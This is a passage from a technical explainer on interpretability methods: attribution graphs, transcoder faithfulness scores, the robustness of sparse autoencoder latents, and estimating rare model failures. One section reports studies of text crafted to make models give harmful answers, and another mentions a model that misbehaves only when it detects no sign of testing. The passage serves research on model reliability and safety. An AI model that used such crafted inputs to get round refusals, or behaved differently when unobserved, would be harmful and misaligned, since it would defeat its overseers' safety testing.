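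Cross-layer transcoders may add to the problem by shortening the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with *per-layer transcoders*, which write only to their own layer, has a chain of latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph replaces the repeated Copenhagen latents with latents in the first layer, so the chain disappears. This makes the graph easier to read, but wrong about the mechanism if the original model uses such a chain. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* that training encourages this kind of error, because an early latent can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

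### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One of their clearest successes was on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first have identified the state as Texas.

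The graph contains both routes. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for naming a capital to activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then suppressed groups of latents in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of latents for California. When they replaced the Texas group with this one on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

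These results are much better evidence than a matching output, because the graph correctly predicted the effects of changing the model's internal state. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer and so forces the effects on latents before that layer to agree with the graph's direct edges. This doesn't apply to the changes in the model's answers, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as the most important check. The swap also suggests that one mechanism handles at least two states. Getting the model to name the capital of some places that aren't US states required stronger changes.

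### Two scores for a graph

Error nodes make it possible to measure how much of a graph consists of unexplained influence. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for this, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas. First, take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same target. The result is a matrix $\hat A$, in which the inputs to each node sum to 1. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

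$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I .$$

If we trace any path back from the answer $t$, it ends at either a token or an error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that comes from the tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{t,e} .$$

The *completeness score* is more lenient. For each latent and for the answer, let $f_v$ be the share of the node's direct input that comes from tokens and latents instead of error nodes. The score is a weighted average of these shares, in which each latent's weight $b_v$ is its total influence on the answer and the answer's own weight is 1:

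$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v f_v\, b_v}{\sum_v b_v} .$$

Here is a toy version of the Dallas graph with invented numbers, one error node and two latents:

| Node | Direct input |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | 100% from the token "Dallas" |
| "say Austin" | 60% from "Texas", 40% from the error node |
| Answer | 50% from "say Austin", 30% from "Texas", 20% from the error node |

"Texas" influences the answer directly (0.3) and through "say Austin" ($0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$), for a total of 0.6. All of its input comes from the token, so the replacement score is 0.6. The error node supplies the other 0.4. For completeness, the shares $f_v$ are 1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 1, so the score is

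$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.6 + 0.5 + 1} = \frac{1.7}{2.1} \approx 0.81 .$$

The replacement score falls as the chain gets longer. If each of six steps in a chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9, but replacement is only $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. Cross-layer graphs generally have shorter paths, which may be why cross-layer transcoders can have a much larger advantage on replacement than on completeness. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, but completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78.

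### Recent scores

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs of cross-layer transcoder on the same 100 prompts, using Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The designs differ in how they choose which latents are active. One is JumpReLU, and the other three select the strongest latents. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest in each of the 36 layers, while their own design, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects the strongest across a whole batch of tokens during training and uses thresholds afterwards.

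| Design | Active latents per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best design, about 38% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes. JumpReLU has the highest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score, which the researchers attribute to its larger number of active latents. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't always mean a more complete graph.

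The prompts were also a favourable selection. They came from the same source as the training data, and Zhuo and colleagues kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly. They excluded easy predictions and any prompt in which the answer had already appeared. This last exclusion removes cases where the model copies a word. Attribution graphs explain copying badly, for a reason that neither score measures.

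High scores don't guarantee an understandable graph either. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a graph made from all of a model's original neurons has a replacement score of 1 because it has no reconstruction error. But its nodes include every polysemantic neuron.

People also read a much smaller graph than the full one. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55, counting removed nodes as error. Their published diagrams are smaller still, and they don't score those because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as latents for "this is a maths problem". Shi and colleagues note a similar gap in earlier work on circuits of SAE latents, where the circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

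### Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is useful, but it is a rough judgement about prompts the researchers chose, with no stated distribution or tolerance, so it doesn't measure coverage. It also dates from early 2025, and better transcoders or added attention nodes could have changed the share since then.

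Tracing fails on some prompts because the crucial step is deciding what to attend to. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but since the attention patterns are fixed, it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

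The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph gives the main cause as a latent that responds to tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three latents that seem to mark the correct option. Intervening on these latents showed that they matter, but how they direct the model's attention is still partly a guess.

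Failures like these can be hard to notice. A graph could have perfect replacement and completeness scores if the token "Sally" activates a latent for saying "Sally", which then produces the answer. Researchers have begun to add attention to the graphs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, now offers graphs with attention nodes for the small model Qwen3 1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS project.

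Unusual prompts cause a more visible failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, but scrambled the letters of the request and mixed upper and lower case. The model refused. Latents related to refusal were active just before its reply, so the graph showed the final part of the computation. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. An analyst couldn't tell from this graph whether the model had understood the request or reacted to the odd spelling. The researchers weren't surprised, since the prompt is far from typical text. The limitation is awkward for safety work, because attackers have good reason to write prompts like this one.

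On a third kind of prompt, the model's answer depends on latents that stay inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that are active by default when somebody asks a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know requires knowing why these latents were inactive, but the graph includes only active ones. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if the analyst already has a suitable comparison in mind.

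Long or complicated prompts are difficult to trace because their graphs are so large. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and the number grows with the prompt's length. Pruning often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Finding no mechanism in a graph is also weak evidence that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but they found latents for these words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not have planned rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have had no latents for the words the model planned.

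### Connections that hold on every input

To get beyond single prompts, researchers look for the part of each edge that never changes. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the formula for two latents in per-layer transcoders. Ignoring attention, the influence of latent $s$ on a later latent $t$ is

$$\underbrace{a_s}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_s \cdot e_t)}_{\text{same on every input}} ,$$

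where $d_s$ is the direction $s$ writes to and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ reads from. The second factor is the *virtual weight* between the two latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of everything $s$ writes before it reaches $t$'s layer. A complete list of virtual weights would describe every direct connection in the replacement model, whatever the prompt.

Unfortunately, most of this list is hard to interpret. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. This is called *interference*. To filter it out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

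$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

Ranking connections by target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) made many more of the top ones interpretable. But TWERA uses averages over a dataset, so the ranking now depends on the inputs. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 5 and is active on one in 10,000 of the tokens that activate the target. Another has a virtual weight of 0.01 and is active on all of them. If both sources have strength 1 when active and the target is equally active each time, the first connection scores 0.0005 and the second 0.01, so the second ranks 20 times higher. But on the rare tokens where the first source is active, it contributes 500 times as much as the second. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one latent always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection scores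 zero.

Virtual weights are easier to interpret when the inputs are restricted. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" in the last digit feed into latents for answers ending in 5. These connections link the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found into a larger mechanism, but that mechanism doesn't predict every result. On 36 + 59, suppressing the latents for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for the final 9 made it answer 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

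The researchers found most global connections outside arithmetic difficult to understand, partly because virtual weights omit influence that passes through attention. Latents can also be too specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single latent was active on all twelve. A connection that explains the answer on one of these prompts may therefore play no part on another.

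The most thorough attempt so far uses a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", although it never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight only makes the model's predictions worse, so it isn't part of a useful mechanism.

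To find such weights, they estimated how much each one changes the model's output on average. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still leaves roughly 50 million weights to interpret in a one-layer model. When they kept only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly. In a random sample, nearly half the weights improved predictions on average, so a better filter probably wouldn't help much. Like TWERA, this filter averages over ordinary text, so it could remove a weight that matters only on rare inputs.

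Turner and colleagues suspect the solution is a better set of units than tokens and transcoder latents. One candidate is the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents closely match a single neuron in both the direction they read and the direction they write. In late layers, these latents often account for about half of all activations. They are also more reproducible than other latents: two transcoders with about 32,000 latents each, trained from different random starts, shared about 9,800 latents, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron.

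The researchers conclude that only the neuron-like latents recur, but that seems too strong for large dictionaries. With a million latents, the two transcoders shared about 22,000, of which fewer than half matched a neuron. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across their whole activation range.

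## Small changes to an input that change its explanation

An attribution graph or a list of active latents describes the model's computation on one prompt. An analyst who changes a word in the prompt has to run the model again and may get a very different description. This is correct if the new word changed the computation. Otherwise, the difference comes from the explanation method, and the first description was less reliable than it looked.

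An explanation can go wrong here in two ways:

- The model's behaviour changes but the explanation doesn't. The bank rule fails in this way when somebody types "payroll" into the reference field of a large transfer.
- The explanation changes but the model's behaviour doesn't. A tool might name the amount as the reason for a decision and then, after somebody adds a comma to the reference, name the country.

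A change in the explanation without a change in the output isn't always an error, because different computations can produce the same output. If an edit to the input switches the model from one computation to another, a good explanation should change too. To call the change an error, we need evidence that the computation stayed the same.

Image models provided an early and extreme example of explanations that don't match behaviour. A *feature visualisation* is an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations were unrelated to what the units responded to in natural images. Accuracy on a standard test fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

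### One token changed

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single token can change an SAE's description of a text. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and short texts, such as news headlines and film review sentences. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and applied the SAE to the activation at the end, where the model is about to name the topic.

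They then replaced one token of the text, or added one, and compared the latents before and after. If $I_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ most active latents on $x$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|I_k(x) \cap I_k(x')|}{k} .$$

They chose each new token for its effect on the latents, did this separately for every position in the text, and averaged the results.

Edits meant to change the description as much as possible reduced its overlap with the original to about 20–30%. The unrelated texts in the study shared less than 30% of their latents before any editing (35% for the smallest model), so by this measure the edited text was about as different from the original as an unrelated text. Edits meant to imitate a particular unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

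Individual latents were also easy to change. One-token edits switched more than 60% of the latents the researchers selected, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. For example, changing "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" dropped one latent from fourth most active to 1,247th. In an earlier version of the paper, edits never switched on the latents that were least active on the original text. The researchers think many of those never activate on any input.

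Edits that weren't chosen for their effect changed the latents much less. When a word was replaced with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the latents stayed the same, and none of the selected latents switched. This is reassuring about single latents but less so about the whole list. If identical texts share 100% of their latents and unrelated texts share about 30%, a synonym moves the list roughly 40% to 50% of the way towards that of an unrelated text.

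### How much the model itself changed

Li and colleagues conclude that their edits manipulate the SAE's description "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations", but their evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. They trained linear probes to identify a text's category from the model's activations, and the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits. They did not report how far the activations moved.

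A probe measures an activation's position along only one direction. If a probe reads the first coordinate and the activation moves from $(5, 0)$ to $(5, 12)$, the probe's output stays the same, although the activation has moved more than twice its original length. The latents depend only on the activation, so if they changed, the activation must have changed too. A useful test would compare the relative distance moved, $\|a' - a\| / \|a\|$, after a chosen edit and after a synonym swap. If the chosen edits moved the activation no further than synonym swaps do, the SAE would be at fault. If they moved it much further, the latents might correctly reflect a large change inside the model.

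The evidence about behaviour is better. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers asked the models what each text was about before and after the edit, and a language model compared the answers. It found no significant difference in at least 94% of the successful one-token edits. So the edits usually changed most of the latents without changing the topic the models gave. Naming the topic is an undemanding test, though, and the edits might have changed the models' behaviour in other ways.

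### Whether a small edit is a small change of meaning

The study also assumes that changing one token changes the meaning only slightly, so that a good description should hardly change. Formally, if $d_x$ is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to get from one text to the other, and $d_c$ is the difference in meaning, then

$$L_1\, d_x(x, x') \;\le\; d_c(x, x') \;\le\; L_2\, d_x(x, x')$$

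for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$.

Neither inequality is both true and informative. The right-hand one holds for all texts if $L_2$ is as large as the greatest possible difference in meaning, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. But it then allows a single edit to change the meaning completely. With a small $L_2$, the inequality is false, since adding "not" to "the treatment is safe" reverses the meaning. The left-hand inequality fails whenever two differently worded texts mean the same thing.

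The published edits vary in how much they change the input's meaning. Changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raises the overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%, but "defenses" is a common word in sports reports, so some of the new latents may well be right. Changing "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" to "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" replaces part of a company's name with a programming term. Only 24% of the latents remain, but the headline is no longer about the company. Other edits leave the meaning almost intact. A sentence praising an actor's performance lost 82% of its latents when a piece of computer code replaced its last word, "again".

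One example avoids the problem because it only requires that the property named by the label is still present. A latent for Gemma 2 9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio at a post, Li and colleagues changed "stabbed several times" to "stabbed Mesozoic times". The edit made the sentence odd, but the man still hurled the radio, and the latent no longer activated on "hurled". The label therefore gives the wrong prediction for that word, regardless of how the edit affected the overall meaning. This single example doesn't show how often such failures occur.

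### Rewording without changing the meaning

Researchers can also test this with paraphrases, which requires no assumptions about small edits. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs, mainly on GPT-2, and varied the number $k$ of latents kept per input.

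Common latents, active at least half the time, almost always survived. Rarer latents, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, survived about 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, and 58% of the time in one with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$. On a larger set of new paraphrases, the rate for rarer latents in the larger SAE was only 47%.

Across nine combinations of dictionary size and $k$, the number of active latents, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the survival of rarer latents from 64.5% to 49.7% on average, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ rose, so the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best had the least stable latents.

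Huang and colleagues trace this to the cutoff for keeping a latent. Suppose an SAE keeps two latents, and the three highest scores are 5, 3.02 and 3. If a paraphrase lowers the second score by just 0.03, the third latent replaces the second in the description. In the SAEs they tested, latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. The cutoff explains the effects of ordinary rewording better than those of the one-token edits, some of which removed latents that had been among the strongest. The study's SAEs for Gemma also use the JumpReLU design, which doesn't keep a fixed number of latents.

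A latent that responds to a particular phrase should drop out when that phrase is removed, so not every latent should survive. The measurements also average activation over a whole text, whereas researchers normally apply SAEs to one token at a time. The result varies by model, and in Qwen2.5 1.5B, rarer latents survived at least 93% of the time.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, report more encouraging results for well-labelled latents. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, and checked whether the latent activated on them. In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents tested had very good labels. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitation does not seem to explain these failures, since human raters found 79%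 of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples.

But Tian and colleagues had first excluded 79% of the latents they sampled. Some were too rare to test. Others often stopped responding to their own examples when the researchers shortened the text to ten tokens on either side, which is itself a small change to the input. They also found that larger dictionaries did worse on average. Huang and colleagues saw a slight decline in Gemma 2 9B, where quadrupling the dictionary with $k$ fixed lowered survival from 67% to 65%.

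Training can reduce the problem somewhat. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for latents that fall below the cutoff on a paraphrase, which raised survival on the new GPT-2 paraphrases from 47% to 56% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The penalty did not help in Gemma 2 9B. In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues replaced random tokens while training SAEs, which reduced feature absorption and narrowed the gap between familiar and out-of-distribution data. The weakness may be partly inherent in sparse descriptions, since *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that distortions that left the object recognisable changed an image's sparse code a lot, although random noise did not.

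### Inputs that stop working when an SAE is inserted

In the cases so far, the latents have changed more than the model's behaviour. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, provide evidence that the latents can also miss something that affects the model's behaviour. They took six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and made a second version of each, replacing the real activation at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. They gave each version harmful requests, either plain or with added text crafted to make one of the versions comply. The table shows how often the model produced a harmful answer.

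| Request | Original model | Model with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| Crafted against the original | 59.4% | 17.5% |
| Crafted against the model with the SAE | 26.8% | 23.2% |

Text crafted against the original model nearly doubles that model's rate of harmful answers, to 59.4%, but has almost no effect once the SAE is added. This comparison overstates the SAE's protection, because the text was not crafted against the modified model. With text that was, the modified model's rate was 23.2%, still far below the original's.

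These figures count against using the SAE as an explanation. The two versions must give different kinds of answer on at least 42% of the inputs crafted against the original (59.4 minus 17.5), so the SAE covers at most 58% of them. On many of these inputs, the latents describe a computation that would end in a refusal, while the real model complies. By the same calculation, the two versions disagree on at least 15% of plain harmful requests.

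The two versions differ only in the reconstruction error, which the later layers of the modified model don't receive. If a crafted input works on the original and fails on the modified model, its success depended on that error. This doesn't show that crafted inputs act through special directions that the SAE discards, because crafted text may be so finely tuned to one model that any disturbance of the activations would stop it working. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that adds random noise to the model's input vectors, which cut the success rate on another model from 94% to 0%. To isolate the role of the discarded directions, they would have to compare the SAE with random changes of the same size and similar statistics, as Lee and Heimersheim did for ordinary text.

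Changing the SAE's settings doesn't settle the question either. In Gemma 2 9B, text crafted against the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that used about 11 latents per token, and 21.2% with one that used about 310. An SAE with fewer latents discards more of the activation but also disturbs the model more, so the pattern fits both explanations. Success also depended on the layer, with a rate of 0.9% when the SAE was at layer 5 and 51.4% when it was at layer 35, compared with 77.3% in the original model.

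Inserting an SAE also does not reliably reduce harmful answers. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 26.1% of the plain requests with the SAE and 18.8% without it. On a separate collection of ready-made prompts designed to get around refusals, the average rate of harmful answers fell with the SAE from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another.

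Saiyed and colleagues compared the strongest latents on different texts by dividing the number that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Two crafted texts scored 0.36 on average, two random texts scored 0.33, and a crafted text and a random one scored 0.09. The researchers conclude that crafted texts converge on a common set of latents, but crafted texts resemble one another hardly more than random texts do. The low score between the two groups is more informative, because it suggests that the latents can distinguish crafted text from random text even when they don't account for its effect on the model.

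## How much can be said about rare inputs

Random testing would almost never have produced the crafted requests on which the SAEs of Saiyed and colleagues failed. A test that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ independent random inputs include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

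$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The same calculation gives the bound on a circuit's coverage from 59 prompts. A "failure" can be a harmful answer or a large mismatch between a model and its explanation.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 million random queries, finds no failures, and releases it to answer a billion. The developer can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which still allows about 3,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one would take 3 billion tests without a failure, three times as many queries as the model will answer after release. Keeping the chance of even one failure below 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion, which would take 300 billion tests without a failure to show.

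The bound also assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If the developer's check misses half of them, a test that finds no failures only shows that the failure rate is below $6/n$.

### When the inputs change

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test queries. Suppose a model fails whenever a query contains a certain odd phrase, which appears in one query in 10 million. A test of 1 million queries has a 90% chance of missing the failure, and the released model would fail about 100 times in a billion queries. If the phrase then spreads online and appears in one query in 1,000, the same model would fail about a million times in a billion queries.

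If no input becomes more than $r$ times as likely as before, the failure rate is still at most $3r/n$. In this example $r$ is at least 10,000, so the bound rises from 0.0003% to at least 3%. An attacker who includes the phrase in every query makes the model fail every time.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a harder case, in which a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign that it is being tested. They suggest using a test distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small. But the failures could then be so rare in that distribution that random sampling would never find one.

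### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

Wu and Hilton call this problem *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to appear in a random sample. They compared two approaches.

*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that cause the event. It draws inputs from a new distribution $Q$ that makes the event more common, then corrects for having done so. If $P$ is the original distribution and $F(x)$ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, then

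$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[F(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x)\right] .$$

For example, suppose a model fails when a prompt starts with "zebra", which happens once in a million prompts under $P$ and half the time under $Q$. Each failure counts as 0.000002, and half the samples fail, so the average is the correct one in a million. But if the model also fails on "quartz", which is ten times as common as "zebra" under $P$ and almost never appears under $Q$, the estimate will usually be 11 times too low, and nothing in the samples would reveal the error.

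Wu and Hilton built $Q$ in two ways. One method treats each position in the prompt separately and makes tokens more likely if they tend to raise the logit of the target output. The other adapts an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. It takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

*Activation extrapolation* records activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach values that produce the event, without searching for inputs that do so. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into the part along one direction and the rest, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial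 ones. If the event has a probability of 1 in 100 million, about 10,000 real samples are enough when it depends equally on two independent parts, but recombining doesn't help when it depends on only one.

They tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, and the event was that the model's top prediction is a particular token. The researchers chose tokens whose probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as measured on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, their score is

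$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, a tenfold overestimate 1.4, and a tenfold underestimate 6.7. The table shows the average scores, where lower is better.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation with QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
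| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both kinds of extrapolation on average. On the four-layer model, estimates from the random walk were typically off by a factor of about five, compared with about 14 for the constant guess.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation, because some events are easier to estimate than to find. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit summary. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. For real models, extrapolation requires correctly modeling how activations behave far from their typical values. QLD assumes that its two parts are independent, and even with many more samples it did not perform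 as well as the search methods, so the assumption seems to cause some of the error.

### Better scores and rarer events

Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, partly because the score is undefined when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, search methods often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens. In July 2026 they proposed a score that handles zeros:

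$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor are penalised about equally. Higher values penalise underestimates more, and $\alpha = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the earlier score.

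They also introduced an estimator that works by *splitting*. It starts with many simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept. If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth, the estimate is $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million.

With $\alpha = 1.5$, this estimator beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The better method therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse.

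The errors are still large. The new estimator is less biased, but its errors vary more from token to token than QLD's. Across the estimators, this variation ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of about 4 to more than 1,000. Some of the simulated activations may also be impossible for any text to produce, the same problem that Grant and colleagues found when researchers change activations by hand. Parulekar and Liu stress that the estimates are "not certified bounds". The reference values are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%.

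*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) studies a different source of rare failures. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a prompt that almost always gets a harmless answer can very rarely get a disastrous one. The method keeps the prompt fixed and adjusts a copy of the model's weights so that the rare answer becomes common. It then uses importance sampling, with the adjusted copy as $Q$, to estimate how often the original model would give that answer.

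The main test was whether a given token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens. For 60 such events in GPT-2 small, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 128 samples from the adjusted model were typically enough to get 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability. For events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token outputs, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Even counting the computation used to adjust the weights, plain sampling needed about 950 times as much computation. The method also worked on the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, though less well.

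The method did less well on more complex events, which required three given words to appear in any order. Counting training, it used less compute than plain sampling for only one of five such events, the rarest. The method also needs a training signal that favours the event, such as the token's probability at each step. If the signal doesn't cover one way the event can happen, the adjusted model may rarely produce the event that way, and the estimate will be too low with no visible sign of the error.

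Yang and colleagues could check such small probabilities because they chose events involving a target token, which the model assigns a probability at every step. Adding these probabilities up along ordinary outputs gives a precise reference even if the token never appears. This shortcut isn't available for an event like "the agent deletes a production database". Their results also don't cover rare prompts. A model's overall failure rate depends on both the prompts it receives and the random choices it makes, and each of these methods deals with only one.

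### Guarantees that cover every input

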